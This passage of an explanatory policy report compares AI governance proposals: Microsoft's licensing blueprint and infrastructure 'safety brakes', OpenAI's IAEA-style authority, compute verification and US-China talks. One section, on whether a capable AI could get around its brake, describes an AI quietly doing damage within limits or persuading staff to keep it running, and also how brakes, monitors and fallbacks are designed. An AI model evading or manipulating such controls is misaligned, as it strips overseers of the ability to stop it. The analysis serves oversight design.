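1. **Choosing a cloud.** The cloud company needs a datacentre licence, assuming that the licence covers training. The start-up has to check that the company has one.
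2. **Before training.** The start-up notifies the agency of the planned run. It may also need a development licence, depending on how Congress interpreted "to develop or deploy".
3. **During training.** The start-up assesses the model's risks and goes through the checkpoints, whatever they turn out to be. The cloud company protects the model from theft and may report the ten weeks of heavy computing to the agency. The agency compares this report with the start-up's notice and finds that they match.
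4. **Before release.** The start-up's own staff and outside experts test the model. The start-up gives the agency the results and applies for a deployment licence. The agency could limit the licence to certain uses.
5. **Release.** The start-up offers the model through an API and runs it in a licensed datacentre, which could belong to a different cloud company. For sensitive uses, the start-up or the cloud company checks who the customers are.
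6. **After release.** The start-up monitors the model and tells the agency about any serious problems. The cloud company continues to protect the model and pass on information about threats.

A hospital software company that used the model to summarise appointments would need no licence of its own, though it would have to follow the usual health and privacy laws. A water company that used the same model to control its pumps would need safety brakes and would have to run the system in a licensed datacentre.

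If the start-up had skipped the notice in step 2, the cloud company's report in step 3 might have revealed the omission. The agency would then have had until the end of training to step in. Operators would need to report unusual computing within days for the agency to use that time, but Microsoft set no deadline for their reports.

The start-up might instead want to publish the model's weights so that anyone could download them. This would be hard to reconcile with the blueprint, since people could run their copies on any suitable computer, licensed or not, and the start-up would have no way to monitor them all. A strict agency might refuse to allow it. Microsoft said it did not want to burden the wider range of AI models and called smaller open-source models important, but it did not explain what would happen to an open model above the threshold. Smith told the Senate in September that the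 effect on open-source models still needed careful thought.

A similar problem arises if a customer adapts the licensed model. Further training on a small set of specialised data may use very little compute and still give the model a new skill. Microsoft did not say whether the original licence would cover the new version, whether the customer would need its own licence, or whether the start-up would have to test the new version. Under a compute threshold, the agency might never hear about the change.

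### Licences across borders

A start-up that had followed all six steps might have had to repeat them in every country where it wanted to sell the model. In his June article, Smith proposed that countries recognise each other's safety certificates for AI systems, as they do for aircraft under standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. He wanted a system certified in one country to be usable in others without modification.

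He hoped to begin with a voluntary G7 code that would include licences for highly capable foundation models and duties for datacentres. The countries that signed it would then put those rules into their own laws. In the same article, he asked for "new regulations" on the models themselves, whereas Microsoft had asked for "new regulations and licensing" in its May blueprint. He may have softened the wording because the EU was already negotiating its own law, but he still wanted licensing in the international code.

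Mutual recognition would save companies money, but it would also make each country depend on the others' regulators. If one country approved models after weak tests, every other country in the agreement would accept them too. Aviation authorities reduce this risk with detailed common standards. No such standards existed for testing highly capable models in 2023, and Microsoft's plan left the tests to be defined later.

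### What would happen to a company that broke the rules?

Microsoft promised to support "effective enforcement" of the licences but proposed no penalties. Its blueprint includes no fines for developers that train a model without giving notice, no punishment for datacentre operators that fail to report a suspicious run, and no provision for the agency to revoke licences, which was the main sanction in Altman's plan.

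Microsoft also did not say where in the government the agency would sit, who would fund it, how quickly it would have to decide on an application, or how a company could appeal. Smith said that licensing should "move forward quickly" so that it would not slow innovation. A deadline for decisions could help, but an agency with too few experts might approve models it had not properly examined.

Congress could have filled many of these gaps by copying the fines, inspections and appeals that regulators in other fields already have. It would have been harder to decide what a cloud company should do if it discovered that a customer had no licence. Losing access to every licensed datacentre could hurt a developer more than a fine, but Microsoft never said whether cloud companies would have to cut off such a customer.

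## How would Microsoft's safety brakes for critical infrastructure work?

Microsoft wanted the law to require safety brakes in certain systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, a water system or a city's traffic. The brakes would disengage an AI that misbehaved. This requirement was separate from the model licences and would depend mainly on what a system was used for.

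### Otis's elevator brake

The idea came from Elisha Otis, an American inventor whose elevators the public distrusted. As Microsoft tells the story, Otis cut the cable holding his elevator above a crowd at the 1854 World's Fair in New York, and the brake caught it at once. People began to trust elevators enough for cities to build taller buildings. Smith told the Senate in September 2023 that city building codes soon required such brakes.

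Microsoft also mentioned circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses, and the systems that help pilots avoid the ground and other aircraft. Smith concluded from such examples that when a failure could do widespread harm, it is often right to make suppliers install a back-up and to make sure that people can use it. He conceded that few AI systems yet had that kind of control over infrastructure, but he wanted governments to start work on the rules already.

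### The four steps

1. **The government decides which systems need brakes.** The US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency already lists 16 critical sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. The government would pick out the high-risk AI systems that control infrastructure.
2. **Developers build the brakes in.** The details would vary, but every system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people or the system itself would have to be able to disengage or deactivate it. Microsoft wanted brakes at several levels of a system, so that one failure would not remove all protection.
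3. **Operators test and monitor the systems.** They would test each system for the particular job it was going to do, and the government would make sure that they did.
4. **The systems run only in licensed datacentres.** The operator's power to intervene would serve as a second layer of protection.

Microsoft was inconsistent about who would build the brakes. The blueprint's foreword assigns the job to operators, but its list of steps assigns it to developers. In September, Smith said that developers should build the brakes and that the companies using the systems should have to prove they could work them. That seems sensible, although "developer" would need a definition. The company that trained a general-purpose model may know nothing about electricity, so the duty would fit better on the company that turned the model into a grid controller.

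Microsoft also set a very high standard of proof, saying it should be "provable" that humans could remain in control at all times. Tests provide weaker evidence, because they can only show that a brake worked in the situations the testers thought of.

### Which systems would need a brake?

Microsoft suggested four criteria as a starting point. The AI system would:

- make choices, or act on them, in ways that affect a large network;
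- take in signals from physical equipment or control that equipment;
- work "autonomously or semi-autonomously", with little or no human direction; and
- carry a serious risk of widespread harm to people, property, the economy or the environment.

The "and" suggests a system would have to meet all four. Suppose an electricity company uses one AI system to balance its grid and another to answer customers' questions.

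Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment. The balancing system reads sensors across the network and adjusts the output of power stations and batteries without waiting for an engineer. It therefore meets the first three criteria. It also meets the fourth, because a serious mistake could black out a region, so it would need a brake.

The customer-service assistant explains bills and takes complaints. It belongs to the same company in the same critical sector, but it sends no instructions to the grid, and a wrong answer affects one household. Microsoft named customer service agents as an example of low-risk systems that would not need the same safety measures.

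The assistant's status could change even if its model stayed the same. If the company let it switch customers' heaters and car chargers on and off to save them money, one error repeated across half a million homes could disturb the whole grid. The company would have to recheck the criteria each time it gave the assistant new powers.

It is less clear what would happen if the balancing system only recommended settings and an engineer approved them. Microsoft did not define "semi-autonomously", so a company might argue that the engineer was in charge even if he approved every recommendation within a few seconds.

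In September Smith suggested that regulators could focus, "at least initially", on highly capable AI systems that met the criteria. This might have left out much of the AI that runs physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. According to the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), companies typically use predictive models close to the machinery and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in their business offices. A modest predictive model could also cause a blackout, so the job a system does would be a better test for regulation than its general ability.

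### What would the brake have to detect?

Otis's elevator brake responded to a single event, the loss of tension in the cable, so nobody had to decide whether the elevator was behaving as intended. But an AI system controlling a power grid may do something surprising because it has made a mistake, or because it has correctly predicted a storm that its operators have not noticed.

The simplest solution is to set physical limits, regardless of the AI's reasoning. The brake engages if the voltage or load on a power line moves outside a safe range. Otis's elevator brake worked in a similar way, and CISA recommends that operators set such thresholds for safe behaviour. However, limits react only after trouble has begun, and they may miss a controller that stays within the range while wearing out equipment or running down reserves.

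A company could also use software that looks for unusual behaviour, which CISA expects operators to adopt as their methods mature. It might catch a problem earlier, but it would raise more false alarms. Suppose the software checks the controller every ten seconds and raises a false alarm once in every thousand checks. That produces about nine false alarms a day. If the controller fails once a year, staff will see more than 3,000 false alarms for each true one. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, and advises companies to know their ratio of false alarms to real faults.

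### Who would decide to stop the AI?

Some of Microsoft's examples of safety brakes, such as elevator brakes and circuit breakers, work automatically. Others depend on a person: a school bus driver has to use the emergency brake, and a pilot decides how to respond to a collision warning. The blueprint requires a system that can disengage when it misbehaves and also "the right people" to use the brake quickly. It does not set out which decisions would be automated and which would be made by staff.

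On a grid, a person may be too slow to apply the brake. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An automatic brake would be faster, but if it acted on every alarm in the example above, the grid would lose its AI controller nine times a day. A reasonable compromise would be for the brake to act automatically when a physical limit is breached and for staff to handle ambiguous warnings. The government would have to approve the limits, since a company that loses money whenever its AI stops has a reason to set them too loosely.

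The cloud company running the datacentre could intervene, but it may know only that a program is running and not what is happening on the grid, so it could switch off the AI at a dangerous moment. It would need to agree in advance with the electricity company about who could give the order. Microsoft expected close and regular coordination between the system's operator, its infrastructure provider and their regulators, but did not say who would make the final decision.

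Letting the cloud company stop the controller also creates a security problem, because an attacker who breaks into the cloud company may be able to stop it too. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving AI systems a permanent way back in, and warns that putting AI in a cloud-based control system may add delays and cybersecurity risks. Microsoft would have let infrastructure companies get a licence for their own datacentres, which would shorten the connection. But one company would then control both layers of protection, and a careless company might neglect both.

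### What happens to a grid without its controller?

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves the machine in a harmless state. An elevator that stops between floors, for example, leaves its passengers annoyed but safe. Stopping a power grid's controller doesn't make the grid safe, because people keep using electricity. The grid therefore needs a fallback, which is another way to do the controller's job.

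Microsoft wanted its brakes, which it described as "fail-safe systems", to be part of a wider approach that included resilience, but did not say what would take over from the AI. CISA is more specific. It wants AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", with a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also tells companies to set thresholds for switching back, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing safety and incident procedures.

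For the electricity company, this might mean keeping its older control software running alongside the AI. When the brake engages, the older software takes over from the last safe settings, probably at greater expense, while engineers find out what went wrong. The company has to maintain both systems and test the handover, which reduces the savings expected from the AI.

The fallback also depends on people. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and suggests training them to keep those skills. Otherwise, a company might find after several years that nobody could run the grid without the AI, and its staff would then have good reason not to use the brake, even if it worked.

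### Could a more capable AI get around its brake?

Microsoft itself raised the objection that an AI system more capable than people might override the brake, or predict how people would respond at every step and work around them.

Its answer in 2023 relied on tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had evaluated GPT-4 for OpenAI and had also tested Anthropic's Claude. The Center checked whether the models could do dangerous things, such as evade human oversight or become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither was capable enough.

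That answer no longer stands in 2026, because it concerned two early models and developers have since built far more capable ones. Microsoft did not expect it to last. It supported the Center's call for more research and used the point to argue for rules on highly capable models. Some lawmakers now treat the possibility as a practical matter. New York requires developers to report incidents in which a model subverts their controls or monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

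Even in 2023, the tests could not have shown whether an AI could turn off a brake, because they examined only the models. The answer depends largely on the brake's design. If the brake is a separate device with its own sensors, and the AI has no connection that would let it change the brake, the AI cannot simply turn it off. A brake that is part of the same software as the AI offers much less protection.

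Separation helps less with an AI that can predict people's reactions. Such a system might do damage slowly without crossing a limit, or give the staff a convincing reason to leave it running. CISA's advice on checking AI output is meant for ordinary errors, but it would help here too, because operators can compare the output with voltage readings, temperature or vibration sensors, or what they can see and hear.

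A simpler precaution is to give the AI less control. CISA says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, and that companies should limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human involved. Microsoft was planning for highly capable models to play a central part in running the grid. If companies follow CISA's advice, fewer will need to depend on a brake.

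### What do later rules require?

Smith wanted governments to begin before the EU's AI Act took effect. In June 2023 he proposed putting safety brakes in the same voluntary G7 code as the licences for AI models. He also thought high-risk AI in areas such as transport, electricity and water might need new international regulators. The later texts below cover parts of his plan, but none combines a compulsory brake with a licensed datacentre.

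The EU comes closest to requiring a safety brake. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to spot anomalies, override the system's output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Article 14's reference to a safe state improves on Microsoft's "disengage or deactivate" because it rules out a stop button that leaves the AI system in a dangerous condition. But it applies to the AI system and does not expressly require another controller to take over the grid. Article 14 also relies on a person to press the button, whereas Microsoft wanted the system to be able to detect its own unintended behaviour. The people overseeing the system need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate",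 so a company and a regulator could disagree about how much human control a particular system needs.

Montana nearly adopted something closer to a full brake and fallback. The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the company would have had to consider the disruption the shutdown might cause. It would also have had to test a fallback and review its plans every year, so that it could keep the facility running without the AI.

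The enacted law dropped these duties. Daniel Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy", according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed in April 2025, requires a company to write a reasonable policy that considers a recognised framework such as NIST's. The company writes the policy "after deploying the system" and the Act sets no deadline, so the AI could be running a power station before the policy exists. The official Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) has the same wording.

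This law's main purpose is to limit the government's power to restrict computing. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill with a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", but MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that legislators removed that requirement.

The Montana law would also treat the electricity company's two systems differently. The customer-service assistant would be exempt if the company's acceptable use policy banned unlawful content. The balancing system would need a policy only if it made, or was a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term missing from the Montana Legislature's list of definitions. A decision to cut power to a town would surely qualify, but a company might argue that thousands of small adjustments to supply would not.

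New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026. Its text, posted on the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) page, also mentioned a risk management policy for infrastructure that AI controls. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill did not become law.

US federal agencies have relied on advice. The Department of Homeland Security's November 2024 framework for AI in critical infrastructure makes recommendations for the different kinds of organisation involved, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as voluntary. CISA's 2025 guidance explains in more detail than Article 14 what should replace a failed AI system, but an electricity company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

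## How would OpenAI's international agency for superintelligence work?

In a May 2023 post, OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect any project building AI above a certain level of capability or computing power. They described the authority in one paragraph, and also called for coordination among the leading developers and research on how to make a superintelligence safe.

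OpenAI's leaders expected the world to need the authority "eventually", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that they had not defined "superintelligence" any further, which left it unclear which system would first need inspection.

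### Coordination and a cap on growth

The founders suggested two ways for developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grew each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement.

OpenAI didn't suggest a specific limit on the yearly growth of frontier AI capability or a way to measure it. Suppose the best model scores 100 on an agreed test and the cap is 20 per cent a year. The leading company could reach 120 within a year and would then have to wait until the next year to go further. A rival at 80 could keep improving until it also reached 120, because the cap applies to the frontier and not to each company. This might make a race less intense, but it would also shrink the leader's advantage, which would give the leader a reason to refuse.

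A company can't know a model's exact score until it has trained the model, so it could exceed the cap by accident. The agreement would need a rule for that case. If the company could still use the model internally, the model might help its staff build the next one, and the cap would achieve little.

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break competition law. In September 2026 Altman said that AI companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But he meant steps such as independent auditors, which are much easier to defend in court than a shared limit on progress.

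A joint government project would avoid that problem, though the governments would have to agree on who controlled it. Altman said in India in February 2026 that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026).

The founders wrote only two sentences about technical safety, which they called an open research question. The authority would need an answer, because it could not test a superintelligence against a safety standard that nobody knew how to write. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

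### What the authority could do

The authority would cover "any effort" above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It would have five powers:

- It could inspect AI systems.
- It could require audits.
- It could test whether a system complied with safety standards.
- It could restrict "degrees of deployment". It might, for example, let a company use a model internally but not sell access to it.
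- It could restrict "levels of security", which presumably means setting minimum protection against theft.

The founders ended this list with "etc.", so they may have had other powers in mind. They did not mention a power to forbid a training run, which a growth cap would probably need, or any penalty for refusing an inspection.

The founders suggested starting with voluntary rules and then moving to national ones. This would give everyone some experience before diplomats had to write a treaty, but a careful company would at first bear burdens that its rivals could avoid. The founders set no date or event that would end the voluntary stage.

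OpenAI wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". This makes agreement more likely, because governments with very different views on censorship could still cooperate on preventing a catastrophe. But the two subjects sometimes overlap. For example, the agency would surely want to know if a model was explaining how to make a new pathogen.

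The founders proposed exempting projects below the threshold partly because they feared that similar rules for weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the most powerful systems. Open-source projects above the threshold would not be exempt.

The founders also argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. But an authority responsible for every effort above a threshold would also have to find hidden efforts, though there might be fewer of them, since developers would probably accept inspection more readily than a ban.

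Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, rejected the plan two days after OpenAI published it. He asked why anyone would entrust the governance of AI to the corporations that created it or to "major governments around the world", and saw the authority as a way to entrench the leading companies.

### How the IAEA inspects

Governments created the IAEA in 1957 in response to the "deep fears and expectations" raised by nuclear technology, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* recounted. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. Since 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material.

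The checks work roughly as follows:

1. **Declaration.** The country tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and reports any changes.
2. **Counting.** Inspectors compare the records with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories.
3. **Monitoring between visits.** Seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens while the inspectors are away.
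4. **Searching for undeclared activity.** After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. It binds only the countries that accept it.

The inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency aims to detect such a loss of unused material within about a month.

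If IAEA inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who informs its 35-country Board of Governors. The board can tell the country to correct the violation, and can report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot fine anyone, seize material or close a reactor.

The results of IAEA inspections depend on how governments respond. The agency's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. The board had reported North Korea to the Council in 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

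### Where the comparison breaks down

The IAEA's rules are strictest for countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An authority for superintelligence would have to start with the countries in the lead, above all the United States and China, and ask them for a kind of access they have never given the IAEA.

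OpenAI's proposed authority would also have more power than the IAEA, on which it is modeled. National regulators decide whether a nuclear power station may operate, and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advice until a country adopts them. An international body that could restrict the release of a company's product would combine the IAEA's inspection powers with regulatory powers like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

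Critics raised such doubts within weeks. In June 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House published an article titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. But the same month, UN secretary-general António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Only the member states could create one.

Supporters can fairly reply that a weak AI agency could grow stronger, as the IAEA did. The treaty that required inspections of all nuclear material in most countries came 13 years after the IAEA's founding, and the Additional Protocol came 27 years after that. But OpenAI's founders thought that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, so their proposed agency might not have had that much time.

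Deciding what counts as a violation is also difficult. A country missing 8 kilograms of plutonium has to explain where they went, but if an AI model behaves badly in one test out of a thousand, its developer and the inspectors may disagree in good faith about whether it is safe.

### What could inspectors count?

Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are difficult to produce. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and give some hope that the authority was practical. TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Inspectors could in principle record each chip as it leaves the factory.

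By a rough calculation, the records would have to be very accurate. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and each chip performed 500 trillion useful operations a second, about 6,300 chips could reach it in a year. If a country declared a million chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could secretly reach the threshold in under eight months. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

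Chips give off no radiation and are easy to transport. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentioned allegations that people had smuggled top-end AI chips. The secret run would need perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. An inspector looking for it might notice this, but an ordinary datacentre can use as much.

Model weights are even harder to account for. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so nothing goes missing from the inventory, as it would if someone stole plutonium. The thief also needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

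To check what chips are doing, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would also keep a record of its training, and inspectors could repeat parts of the calculation to see whether the record matched the snapshots. They would check only a sample of chips, since checking them all would be impractical.

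James Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggested building compliance checks into the hardware. A separate processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce agreed rules, and a protective enclosure would make tampering difficult. This could let a country prove it was following the rules without showing inspectors its models.

The IAEA relies on measurements that laboratories have refined for decades, whereas hardware checks of this kind would require chipmakers to redesign their products, and chips already in use would lack them. A government that owned the chips would also have plenty of time and money to try to defeat the enclosure. Compute is probably the best thing to track, but an authority that relied on it would also need other evidence, such as whistleblowers and intelligence reports.

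### Other international designs

Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated jobs that OpenAI's founders had largely left to one authority or to the companies. They considered four bodies:

- An expert commission would try to establish a scientific consensus on the risks and benefits of advanced AI.
- A governance organisation would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. This one comes closest to OpenAI's authority.
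- A partnership of governments and companies would give more countries access to advanced AI.
- A safety project would bring leading researchers together and give them the compute and models they needed.

An expert commission could start work without inspecting anyone, and its findings might help governments agree on a threshold. Access to AI could also persuade countries without leading laboratories to accept the rules, much as access to nuclear technology encouraged countries to accept the IAEA. But sharing powerful models could also spread dangerous abilities.

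In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different solution to the inspection problem, an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

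Aviation has a similar arrangement. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that another country's regulator falls short of international standards, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States. Certification would also address a weakness in Microsoft's mutual recognition plan, under which every country would have to trust the others' tests.

Trager's plan gives countries a commercial reason to cooperate, which OpenAI's founders did not offer. It would work well against a small country that wanted to sell software abroad, but less well against the United States or China, which few members could afford to boycott. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue outside the system.

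Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped popularize the term, would rely more on companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more corporations, with stronger corporate governance, a government framework for responsible development and wide international shareholding. International agreements could be added "to whatever extent is desirable and feasible". Foreign shareholders would share in the profits without waiting for a treaty, but a pension fund with a few shares would have little control over the technology and no right to inspect it.

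### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and especially wanted the body to be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. He did not mention inspections or a threshold. The headline of Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) described a call for a "Global AI Regulator", which was firmer than what he said.

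By July Altman was instead calling in the *Financial Times* for a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others to set standards and analyse risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This resembles the incentive in Trager's plan. It is less clear why China would join a forum led by its main competitor.

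Later that month, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), described American laws as groundwork for a US-led global framework. As in 2023, OpenAI wanted countries to act before any international body, but it now sought common standards instead of an inspectorate.

On 21 September OpenAI set out this approach in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It was particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The standards could cover how to measure capabilities, how people should supervise automated research, and when a developer should report an incident. National AI safety institutes and other technical bodies would develop the standards together. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards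 For Frontier AI*, OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements.

In 2023 OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could restrict deployment. A common standard can help regulators compare evidence, but a company that fails it may face no consequence unless a country has made the standard law.

Two days later, Altman briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had convened. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would remain under human control, and that countries should be able to compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* reported him saying that countries that compete and dislike each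 other had cooperated over powerful technologies before.

At the same meeting, the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, urged governments to adopt binding international frameworks, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

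President Trump had already told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Guterres asked for "credible and independent oversight", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. An authority that the United States refused to join could not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without their consent.

### What the US-China dialogue provides

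Trump and President Xi Jinping did agree on something narrower that week. After their summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean the talks concern only the far more powerful systems OpenAI's founders had in mind.

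If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain that it was not an attack. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not given a starting date, defined which incidents would justify a call or listed what information each side would share.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government promised to admit inspectors, accept audits or limit its most powerful models. Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the US was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

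On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be a useful start, because inspectors would need common tests. But each country would still test its own models and decide what to tell the other.

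The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very difficult to verify, because an outsider would have to know how a military makes its decisions. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

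### From a growth cap to limits relative to people

On 30 November Altman and Brockman revived part of their 2023 plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limiting how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds.

The 2023 cap would have limited the speed of progress, so AI could still have eventually advanced far beyond human understanding. The new limits would apply to the gap between AI and human understanding, and could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The two men argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably acted as people intended, if nobody could understand it. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control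 of the future, and wanted every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

This time they suggested a measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Each time the model predicts the next token, it gives a probability to the token that actually follows. For N tokens, with probabilities p1 to pN:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

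OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and base the first threshold on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The idea built on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Pachocki acknowledged that values were hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure missed gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. TechCrunch reported his comments, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cited that report. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity over time, but the figures came from its internal code and outsiders could not check them.

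An independent body could solve part of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text. It would need access to models before release, which is close to the inspection power the founders requested in 2023. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman did not name such a body or say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

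## Which models did the multi-lab frontier regulation paper want regulated?

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues asked governments to regulate "frontier AI models", by which they meant highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They did not think any model then on the market was that dangerous, so they had the next generation in mind. An appendix set out several ways to make the definition precise enough for a law, including a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

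### How 24 people came to be authors

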